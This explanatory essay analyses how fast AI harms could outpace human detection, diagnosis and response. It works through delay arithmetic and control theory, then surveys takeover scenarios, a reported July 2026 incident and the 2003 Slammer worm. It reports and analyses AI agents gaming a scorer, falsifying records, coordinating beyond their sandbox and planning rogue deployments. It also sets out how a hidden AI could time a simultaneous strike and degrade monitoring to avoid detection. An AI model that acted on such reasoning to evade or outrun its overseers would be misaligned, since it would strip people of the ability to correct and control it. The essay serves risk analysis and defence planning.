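# Speed, simultaneous action and human response time in arguments about AI catastrophe

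## The argument from speed, and what a response time consists of

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest on the claim that many AI systems acting at once could finish doing harm before people had noticed it, worked out what it was, decided what to do and done it. These systems are mostly AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools such as a web browser or a command line. In the most extreme version, the harm is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control against the will of the people responsible for them. Milder versions concern damage to computer networks, markets or power supplies. The problem is older than AI agents, since engineers, stock exchanges and armed forces have long had to deal with processes that run faster than a person can react.

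### The premises and the two conclusions

The argument compares how long a harm takes to complete with how long the defenders take to respond. Response time here means the time from the start of a harmful event to an effective counteraction. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The harm completes in less time than the defenders' response time.
2. It strikes so many targets that the defenders have no reserve or repair capacity left.
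3. Nobody can undo it afterwards.
4. No automatic barrier acts sooner. (An automatic barrier is a device or rule, set in advance, that halts or limits a process without waiting for a person. A household fuse is one.)
5. No earlier warning was available and usable.

If all five hold, people cannot prevent the catastrophe by reacting to it. The argument needs all five because each rules out a different way of avoiding catastrophe. Speed alone does not make an event catastrophic, since a blackout can happen in seconds and still be repaired. Exhausted repair capacity also differs from irreversibility. A town with no spare transformer can order one, but nobody can revive the dead or make a published list of passwords secret again. The word "usable" matters in premise 5 because a warning gives people no extra time to respond if nobody understands it or if it reaches nobody with the power to act.

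People who take the argument seriously draw two opposed conclusions from it. One is to automate the defence, which would make premise 4 false. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, gives everyday examples of responses that cannot wait for a person's approval, such as slowing down a burst of attempts to log in with stolen passwords or isolating a computer that is leaking data. The other conclusion is to limit what machines may do unattended, so that a fast harm cannot start, cannot reach many targets or cannot include irreversible steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, gives a reason for such limits when it warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, and that some of their actions may be irreversible. Limits that apply before an agent acts do not depend on stopping or reversing the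 action afterwards.

### The parts of a response time

A response has four parts: detection (somebody notices), diagnosis (somebody understands what is happening), decision (somebody with the authority to act chooses an action) and execution (the action takes effect). This division follows research on how control-room crews fail at nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) sorts crew performance into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Teamwork is involved in the other four, because one person may see the alarm, another may understand it and a third may have the access needed to act.

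People often detect a problem before they can diagnose it, and the delay can be long. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the power to stop an AI system, reports that engineers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper focuses mainly on the decision, and observes that the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. In that situation, the time a decision takes includes the time needed to find someone entitled to make it.

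The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell arranged human action on a scale of powers of ten, which MacKenzie (2026) reproduces and extends in *Looking Back to the Future*. A deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, a simple operation one second and a small unit of work ten seconds. Reasoned tasks take minutes to hours, and social processes take days to months. A reflex is at the bottom of this range and an institution's decision is near the top, a million to a hundred million times slower. Institutions can respond much faster by using pre-authorised actions, which a responsible person has approved beforehand for a defined class of situations. This removes the slowest part of the response, and the institution only has to decide whether the situation belongs to the class.

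Nuclear engineers have made this a design rule. According to GlobalSpec's summary, American Nuclear Society Standard 58.8 sets minimum times that a safety analysis must allow for operators to respond, and uses them to determine whether a safety action can be left to a person or must be automatic. The NRC has also funded research on how to estimate the probability that an operator's task takes longer than the time available before the undesired consequences. This is a more careful version of premise 1 because it treats a response time as a range of possible times.

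### Speed

The effect of a delay depends on how the harm grows. If a harm doubles every hour, it grows 64-fold during a six-hour response and 8-fold during a three-hour response. Halving the response time from six hours to three therefore cuts the harm to an eighth, and each further hour saved halves it again.

Saving an hour reduces the harm by the same amount whichever part of the response it comes from. Suppose the six hours consist of two for detection, one for diagnosis, two for decision and one for execution. A machine that carries out the chosen action instantly saves one hour, but the harm still grows 32-fold over the remaining five. Most of the gain has to come from noticing and deciding sooner rather than from a faster off switch.

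Variation in response time also matters. If harm doubles every hour, a response that always takes six hours lets it grow 64-fold. If the response instead takes three hours half of the time and nine hours the other half, the average is still six hours, but the harm grows 260-fold on average (the mean of 8 and 512). Under exponential growth, occasional slow responses account for most of the harm, and an organisation that reports only its average response time doesn't show how slow they are.

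Growth of this kind ends when it runs out of targets. A harm that starts on one of a thousand computers and doubles every hour needs about ten hours to reach them all, so defenders who respond in six hours catch it at 64. If it doubles every thirty minutes, it reaches all thousand in about five hours, before the same defenders respond. Premise 1 is therefore false in the first case and true in the second, even though the defenders' response time is the same. Extra targets offer little protection, because going from a thousand computers to a million takes only another ten doublings.

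### Simultaneity

A harm that strikes many places at once can also overwhelm the people responding to it, even if it doesn't grow. If there are three repair crews and each takes two hours to repair a site, a single failure is fixed in two hours. If thirty sites fail together, the crews need ten rounds of repairs, which take 20 hours. Each crew works as fast as before, but the last sites wait 18 hours for a crew, and faster detection would hardly shorten that wait.

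Whether the wait matters depends on how long each site can hold out. If every site has six hours of battery power, the crews save only nine of the thirty. Saving all thirty would take ten crews, more than three times the number that ordinary failures justify. Few organisations pay for that, so premise 2 can be true even of defenders who handle ordinary failures well.

Simultaneous action here means action on many targets within one response time of the defenders, whether or not anyone planned it together. It can happen without planning through common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a model or a flaw. Gunter Stein's *Respect the Unstable* (2003), a lecture on the control of dangerous machines, explains that an aircraft's control system can survive the failure of one channel if it has three and follows the majority. By his figures, even very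 good equipment fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation. If three channels each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, two of them will fail within the same hour about three times in a million hours. But a shared design error affects all three at once, so voting can't correct it. Such an error would cause about three times as many losses as the independent failures even if it struck only once in 100,000 hours. This is why the X-29, an experimental American jet, carried three digital channels and three analogue backups with different control rules, and why the Space Shuttle had a fifth computer unlike the other four.

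AI agents have a similar weakness if many of them run on the same model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The test measured answers rather than harmful actions, so it does not show that agents would go wrong together in the field. It does count against the popular safeguard of having one AI model check another's work, because the checker may well make the same mistake.

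### Correcting something that keeps growing

The six-hour example treats the response as a single event. Many defences work continuously instead. A pilot or a thermostat measures a deviation, pushes against it, and measures again, which engineers call feedback. In the simplest kind the push is proportional to the deviation. Let *y* be the size of the deviation, *a* the rate at which it grows if nobody interferes, *k* the strength of the correction, and τ the delay before a measurement turns into a push. Then

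dy/dt = a·y(t) − k·y(t − τ)

Without a delay, any *k* larger than *a* brings the deviation down to zero. With a delay, the correction is always based on an out-of-date deviation. If the correction is too weak, the deviation keeps growing. If it is too strong, it continues after the deviation has vanished and drives the system off in the opposite direction, and each swing is larger than the last. The range of strengths that avoid both failures narrows as the delay gets longer, and no strength works once *a* times τ reaches 1.

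Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) work this case out in full in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*. If the deviation grows at rate a and the correction has strength k, the system stays stable only if the delay is below arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²). This limit is close to 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times, when the correction is barely stronger than the growth. It falls as the correction gets stronger, so pushing harder to make up for being late makes matters worse. For a deviation that doubles every hour, the delay must be under 87 minutes even with the best choice of strength. The limit drops to 52 minutes if the correction is twice as strong as the growth, and to 24 minutes if it is five times as strong.

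Stein illustrates the same difficulty by balancing a stick on his hand. A long stick falls slowly and is easy to balance. A short one falls faster, and somewhere below a foot and a half balancing becomes very hard, because a person's corrections are good only up to about two cycles per second. In some conditions the X-29 was as unstable as a one-foot stick, with a small pitching motion doubling in about 0.12 seconds. No pilot could be expected to fly it for long without automatic help. The pilot therefore depended on the flight computers, and Stein says that if the controller fails, "you eject or you die". Automatic defence against fast AI systems would create the same kind of dependence.

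The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to proportional correction, and more sophisticated methods can handle longer delays. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) studied linear controllers with fixed settings that must cope with every delay from zero up to some maximum. As Ringh (2018) restates their result, that maximum is at most 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times. Controllers whose settings vary over time can in theory tolerate even longer delays. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that when the delay is known, a controller can instead predict where the deviation will be when the correction takes effect, and respond to that. But any error in the current measurement grows along with the deviation, so a forecast over six doubling times multiplies it 64-fold. Prediction also requires a reliable model of the process, which is hard to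 get when the process is an opponent that may change its methods.

### Why a late emergency stop can still work

People who are more than 1.44 doubling times late may still be able to stop the harm from growing. The calculation concerns a deviation that can run in either direction and needs constant balancing, such as the tilt of an aircraft. An outbreak of malicious software differs in that once it is down to zero, it stays there. An emergency stop requires no balancing. Cutting the power or the network connection sets the growth rate to zero, however large the harm has become, and it has to succeed only once. It can work after six doubling times or after ten, though the harm will already have grown 64-fold or about 1,000-fold.

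That holds only if the stop reaches everything the harm has reached. Stein points out that a controller of limited power can stabilise an unstable system only while the deviation is small; beyond a certain size, even full power can't correct it. The same is true of a clean-up. Suppose a team can clear 100 infected computers an hour and the infection doubles every hour. Once more than 144 computers are infected, new infections outnumber repairs and the team never catches up. Starting from one computer, the infection passes that point after seven hours and ten minutes, so the team can clear it if they start at six hours but not if they start at eight. A switch that disconnects the whole network at once has no such threshold, but it also leaves users without the network.

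### People in the loop and on the loop

How much of a response time counts against the defenders also depends on the person's role. A human in the loop must approve before the system can act, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it.

An agent might take 600 actions an hour while a reviewer needs one minute to check each. If the reviewer is in the loop, only 60 actions an hour get through, so the agent runs at a tenth of its speed or the organisation hires nine more reviewers. No action happens faster than people can judge it, provided they do judge it. If the reviewer is on the loop, the agent keeps its speed, and if the reviewer needs ten minutes to spot a problem and intervene, the agent completes 100 actions in the meantime. Only this second arrangement, which is the one that makes agents worth having, exposes the defenders to premise 1.

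Some proposals compromise between automating defence and limiting autonomy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, with software that identifies which of the agent's other planned steps don't depend on the held action and lets those proceed. Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum load per reviewer; when the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* moves the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a class of actions that the machine may take at full speed because the organisation can reverse them in time. Anything outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not do it. This rule allows automatic defence while limiting autonomy, so the two conclusions from the argument are less opposed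 than they look, at least where the useful defensive actions are reversible. They still conflict where the only action fast enough to help is irreversible.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, and leaves people least prepared for rare emergencies. A person who has watched for months without acting needs some time just to take back control, and the harm keeps growing in the meantime.

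## Takeover scenarios in which AI systems act everywhere at once

In the best-known takeover scenarios, AI systems prepare in secret for a long time and then act in so many places at once that nobody can respond. More recent versions start from a real incident, and some don't require a plan.

### Hidden preparation and an open strike

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the takeover story its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* sets out his four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. Third, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the fourth stage, once it is strong enough to do without secrecy. It might begin that stage with a strike, timed in advance, against humanity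 and any automatic systems able to oppose it. Bostrom adds that an AI certain that nobody could interfere might not bother to target people directly.

Bostrom's scenario depends heavily on the assumption that the AI has "superpowers" in fields such as strategy, meaning abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Slow reactions would be only one of humanity's weaknesses against such an AI.

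Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the strongest claim about speed. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he writes that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. He thinks such a system could soon do without human infrastructure, so people must make it safe on the first attempt, because failure would leave no survivors to try again. One of his reasons is that the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero could learn by playing millions of games under fixed rules, and no system can practise taking over the world in that way.

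Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, does not assume that the AI systems have superhuman ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Working day and night, 300 million copies would put in as many hours as 1.26 billion people working 40-hour weeks. The danger he describes comes from the number of copies and their shared aims. His figure is projected from estimates of computing power, and his argument assumes that the copies would want to defeat humanity.

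Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's thesis, as Soares explained it to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, is that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, literally everybody will most likely die. His main reason is that developers grow AI models rather than build them. They adjust trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and when it misbehaves they cannot find and correct a faulty line of code. This is a reason to doubt that people can control such a system, but it implies nothing about how fast a takeover would be. The book's illustrative story is mostly about an AI expanding in secret.

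### Why a planner would act everywhere at once

Suppose an AI must take ten targets and the defenders need six hours to respond. If it takes one target an hour, it holds six when the defenders act, and the other four are alert. If it takes all ten in the first hour, the defenders act five hours too late. A simultaneous attack gives no target early warning and leaves no untouched defender to help the others.

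The researcher Carl Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview, that many safety schemes rely on one AI to police the rest. He argued that if all the AIs want to take over and act at the same time, none of them will interrupt another. Yudkowsky expects the same failure because he thinks sufficiently intelligent AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code.

Acting everywhere at once also makes a plan harder to carry out, though, and the scenarios seldom account for this. Every part has to work the first time, because the planner can't learn from a failure at one target before attacking the next. If each of ten independent actions has a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance overall, the planner needs about 99% on each. So Yudkowsky's problem of having to succeed on the first attempt applies to the AI as well as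 to the people trying to make it safe. The AI could rehearse, but somebody might notice the rehearsal.

### Failing together without a plan

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, describes a takeover scenario that doesn't require the systems to agree with one another. He argues that training may produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is often a good way to score well. These systems behave well as long as that helps them gain influence. Meanwhile, society relies on them for more and more of its work, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. After that point, the systems have more to gain from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate.

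A local shock then sets off the failure. Christiano mentions wars, natural disasters and cyberattacks. A few automated systems go wrong in response and make the disturbance larger, which puts other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, and they go wrong too. This resembles a bank run, in which depositors don't coordinate but each has the same reason to withdraw as soon as the others do.

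These scenarios add an incentive to common-mode failure, and the evidence for them is uneven. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), by Sienicki and Sienicki, makes the modest claim that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Kim and colleagues' finding that language models often give the same wrong answers supports that claim, but it doesn't support the further claim that the models are waiting until betrayal is to their advantage.

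The defenders' task is also different, because they can see dependence on a shared model building up even if there is no conspiracy to uncover. For example, a regulator can ask which banks and hospitals run on the same model. An automatic barrier that doesn't itself rely on that model is more likely to work here than against a planner who has studied the barrier in advance.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

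In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, based a forecast on this incident in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, in Tom's Guide, quotes his reasoning at length. The agents had acted as a devoted collective and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused catastrophic damage. Because AI is improving at an accelerating rate, he worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control).

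Only the first step of this is an observation, and the rest is extrapolation. Amodei also points to similar but less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, which show that the behaviour isn't peculiar to OpenAI. His window runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027. His claim is about what a swarm could be capable of, and he gives no probability that one will do it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that the warning came with a plan for slowing development, so he was describing a danger he hoped to avert.

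Amodei puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than one per cent of the more than $100 trillion the world produces each year. That would be an enormous disaster, but people could recover from it. He reaches worse outcomes only by adding that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The word "persistent" probably matters more to the argument from speed than the dollar figure, because a botnet that nobody can remove would satisfy the premise that the harm cannot be undone.

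Sabin (2026) asked security professionals about the forecast for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, and they disagreed. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel found the idea "far-fetched" and said Amodei had not shown how to get from the concept to reality. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, thought persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, since they need to compromise only a few widely used software providers.

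Dhamani and Madduluri can both be right. The variety of networks makes it hard to seize them all, but very different networks may still run software from the same supplier. Their answers count against Amodei's phrase "the entire internet" but not against his damage figure.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a more practical difficulty. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on other people's devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and a great deal of computing power. If the models are commercial, the provider can monitor their use and cut it off. If they are open models that anyone can download, the attackers still have to pay for computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". It works only while somebody outside the swarm controls the computers and is watching how they are used. Sabin also notes that the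 agents in the July incident were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous activity, switched off. A swarm that began in ordinary use would first have to get past these classifiers.

### Cotra and Christiano on the warning from July

Ajeya Cotra took part in an independent investigation of the July attack. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the investigation. At the end of August 2026, she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. She wrote that, compared with the cheating on tests that was known six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

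Cotra bases her "50%" mostly on what the agents were inclined to do. Earlier cases involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July more than a thousand agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found ways to communicate, divided up long projects and tried to falsify the records of their own work. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. As an investigator, Cotra had first-hand evidence for all this. The "50%" is her impression of progress towards takeover, which nobody knows how to measure. It doesn't mean that takeover has a 50% chance of happening or that half the time before it has passed.

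She predicts that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of themselves that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The six-month estimate covers only this first step, but she thinks the steps that follow could plausibly end in takeover. The hidden agents would recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would hand over more of its work to AI and gradually lose control of its operations. By then governments and armies might depend on the same systems, and the agents could seize power by force.

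Christiano describes a similar scenario in recent lectures in Toronto, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and someone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He says that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports such numbers, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

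According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, gives the stages he imagines: AI systems gain control of one company, spread through the internet, take over other organisations and win human allies. Each success makes the next one easier, and there may never be a moment when everything happens at once, unlike in the older texts, where an AI stays hidden until it can win in a single move.

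Many readers will doubt that such an incident would escalate, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recognises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He shares Christiano's alarm, but lists several ways the process might end early. The AI systems might get the score they were pursuing and stop seeking further control. The risks might deter them from starting. Or people might notice in time to fix the problem. The July attack doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because the agents in it were trying to fool an automated scorer and had no need to hold on to power afterwards.

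### Physical limits and failed attempts

A takeover takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step, and many of the steps are physical. Software can copy itself in seconds, but factories take years to build and machines need time to travel. AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. AI systems that disabled humanity before they could do this work themselves would soon stop running.

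The usual reply is that the slow physical steps can happen before the strike. People might carry them out willingly, since companies already build data centres and robots for commercial reasons. In Cotra's sequence, too, humans keep handing over work because it suits them. This is a good answer to the claim that a takeover is physically impossible. But it makes the whole scenario slower, because every physical task removed from the strike becomes part of the preparation.

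Another objection is that an incomplete attempt would reveal the plan. Unless the planner is close to infallible, at least one of ten actions is likely to fail. A patient AI could reduce this risk by waiting until it was nearly certain of success. But waiting is also risky, because developers keep retraining and replacing their models. An AI that expects to lose its chance may have reason to act before it is ready, and a failed attempt would warn people.

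However, they might not recognise it. In November 2026 technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's suspicion that superintelligence could be responsible, but said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigators found ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug, and officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI. Somebody would have to distinguish a failed takeover attempt from many accidents of this kind.

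An AI could also add to the confusion deliberately. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks it could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, an ordinary person could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI, or from a government or technology company abusing it. This confusion would make it take longer, perhaps by weeks, to diagnose the problem and decide how to respond, even if detection took only minutes.

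### Traces of preparation

Preparing for a takeover takes computing power, money, communication and probably human helpers, all of which leave traces. Lee's leash is an example, because a company that supplies models or computers can see when somebody is using a lot of them.

The traces would probably be faint. The agents in July experimented with falsifying their records even though, as Cotra points out, they were not trying hard to be sneaky. Gibbs reports Christiano's observation that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check AI. Shulman's worry would then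 apply to the checkers, which may not report systems whose aims they share.

These replies are strongest against evidence that the AI produces, such as its explanations, its test results and any logs it can edit. Records of electricity use, computer rentals and payments are harder to falsify, because other parties keep them too. But if the rogue copies ran inside an AI company's own data centres, they would add only a small amount to the company's very large legitimate use of electricity and computing, and an outsider could see the total without realising that anything was wrong.

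### Extinction and loss of control

Even a successful strike might leave survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, considers whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It concludes that this would be immensely difficult but cannot be ruled out. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people to avoid detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

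People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that evidence that AI could cause terrible disruption is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. That claim needs a separate argument explaining why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

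People who believe in a takeover can reply that an AI doesn't need to kill everyone. Christiano defines a takeover as successful once nobody can stop the AI, and he thinks this would be terrible even if nobody died. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, which people could suffer while alive and prosperous. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that everyone would die and can no longer take irreversibility for granted. Survivors under a hostile or indifferent AI might eventually regain control unless something prevents it. In a planned takeover, the AI itself would presumably have to do so, which again makes its ability to maintain its own hardware important.

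### The response time that counts

The objections keep leading back to the preparation, and a simple comparison shows how much follows from that. Let the preparation last for a time P and the strike for a time S. Suppose that people detect the first recognisable sign at a time D after the preparation begins, and need a further time R for diagnosis, decision and execution. They stop the takeover if

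D + R < P + S

D + R is the response time as defined earlier, except that the harmful event now begins with the preparation. If the preparation takes 26 weeks and the strike takes an hour, the length of the strike, S, hardly matters. Slowing the strike to ten hours gives the defenders nine more hours, while spotting the preparation a week sooner gives them 168. As long as the preparation is detectable, an AI gains far more by staying hidden, or by making people hesitate once they have found something, than by making a fast strike even faster.

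Detection depends partly on luck. Suppose that each week of preparation has a 5% chance of producing a sign that people recognise. Over 26 weeks, the chance that they see at least one is 74%, but a sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If the defenders need eight weeks, only the first 18 weeks count, and their chance of stopping the takeover is 60%. If they need 20 weeks, it falls to 26%. Institutions that respond in eight weeks instead of 20 would therefore more than double their chances, even though both response times are far longer than a strike that lasts an hour.

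These figures assume that the chance of detection is the same each week and independent of other weeks. A capable AI would try to lower that chance by compromising the monitoring. If it cut the chance from 5% to 1% a week, defenders who need eight weeks to respond would succeed only 17% of the time. Cotra's sequence is alarming even though it unfolds over months, because the hidden agents damage the detection systems early and so make every later week safer for themselves.

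The need to strike many targets at once can help the defenders during this period, because the AI has to prepare at many sites. If each site independently has a 0.1% chance of discovery, an AI that prepares 100 sites has about a 10% chance of having at least one discovered. With 1,000 sites the chance is 63%. A strike on more targets is therefore harder to keep secret, provided that whoever finds one site tells the other defenders and they know what to look for. If the same trick hides every site equally well, the chances are not independent and extra sites add little risk of discovery.

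For planned takeovers, the comparison favours inspection and limits on autonomy over faster automatic defence. Limits on what AI systems may access make the preparation longer or more visible, and people can apply them at a human pace. An automatic defence would act only in the last hour, against an opponent that had months to study it. The speed of the strike becomes decisive if the preparation leaves no recognisable signs or nobody acts on them. It can also be decisive in Christiano's unplanned version, where a breakdown may have no preparation beyond society's growing dependence. Automatic barriers are more useful there, because they can stop one failure from setting off the next.

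### A loss of control with no strike

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coordinated seizure of power. Economies and states serve human interests partly because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI does the work and carries out the orders, and the companies that own it fund the state through their taxes, people lose that leverage even if they keep the vote. These effects reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to shape laws, which can further weaken human influence.

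This account does not depend on machines reacting faster than people. Each step could take years, and the public might fully debate all of them. But every step looks profitable or convenient, and anyone who refuses it loses ground to competitors. An emergency stop would not help much, because there is no single event to stop and the systems would be doing what their owners wanted.

Speed still matters because even a slow harm can grow faster than institutions respond to it. If the share of public decisions that people leave to AI doubled every two years, and a government needed six years to pass and enforce a law to limit it, the share would grow eightfold in the meantime. The response time might also lengthen as reliance on AI grew, since a ministry that depends on AI for its analysis and drafting would find it hard to regulate AI without that help.

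The danger is more serious if people cannot reverse the delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not show that humans have been disempowered, because they may still have the right to decide, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Governments could test whether delegation is reversible by running an important service without its AI systems for a week and recording what fails.

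The gradual and sudden accounts are also compatible. An AI that wanted to seize power would need access to infrastructure, machines to do physical work and the trust of officials. If society had already given it these openly, for ordinary commercial reasons, most of the preparation would be done. The AI would then have much less to hide, and defenders would have far fewer weeks in which to catch it.

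## The Slammer worm of 2003: an outbreak that was over in ten minutes

The takeover scenarios are conjectures, but one computer worm did finish spreading before people could respond. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone clicking on anything. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software SQL Server. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treat that as a minimum, because their monitors could not see every infected machine.

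### What the worm disrupted

Slammer did harm through the traffic it created. Each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed, which blocked networks and crashed equipment, though the worm carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Customers could not complete transactions at most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines, according to a Reuters report that Smith (2003) forwarded to a security mailing list. A spokeswoman said in ATM Marketplace's *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003) that many of the machines were working again by mid-afternoon. Outside Seattle, emergency dispatchers serving two police departments and at least 14 fire departments worked with paper and pencil for hours, CBS News reported.

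The worm also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the display of the plant's main safety readings was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. The plant had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor vessel's steel cap, CBS News reported. In a letter on file at the NRC, Representative Edward Markey asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running.

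The effects at the plant came much more slowly than the infection. Computers slowed down in the morning, but the safety display did not fail until 4:50 p.m., about 16 hours after the outbreak began. Staff could have disconnected the infected server in that time if they had known what was wrong. The repair was simple, because Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory and switching the server off erased it. Slammer therefore lacked the persistence that makes Amodei's imagined botnet so dangerous. Staff installed Microsoft's patch before reconnecting the server, so that the worm could not return.

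### The arithmetic of the spread

An infected machine tried internet addresses at random. At first, almost every vulnerable machine it found was a new victim, so the outbreak grew exponentially. Later, more and more attempts reached machines that already had the worm. Let *a* be the infected share of the vulnerable machines at time *t*, and *K* the rate at which one infected machine infects others at the start. Once a share *a* has the worm, each infected machine finds new victims only at the rate K(1 − a), so

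da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population that mixes at random. Its solution is

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the machines.

In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a technical report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by the doubling time gives *K*, which is 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute. The report gives about seven infections per minute, or one per doubling time. *K* is lower because new victims in the continuous equation start infecting others immediately. If one of 75,000 vulnerable machines is infected at the start, *T* is ln(74,999)/*K*, or about 138 seconds.

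| Time since the first infection | Infected machines in the model |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 133 |
| 1½ minutes | 1,500 |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 |
| 2½ minutes | 54,900 |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 |

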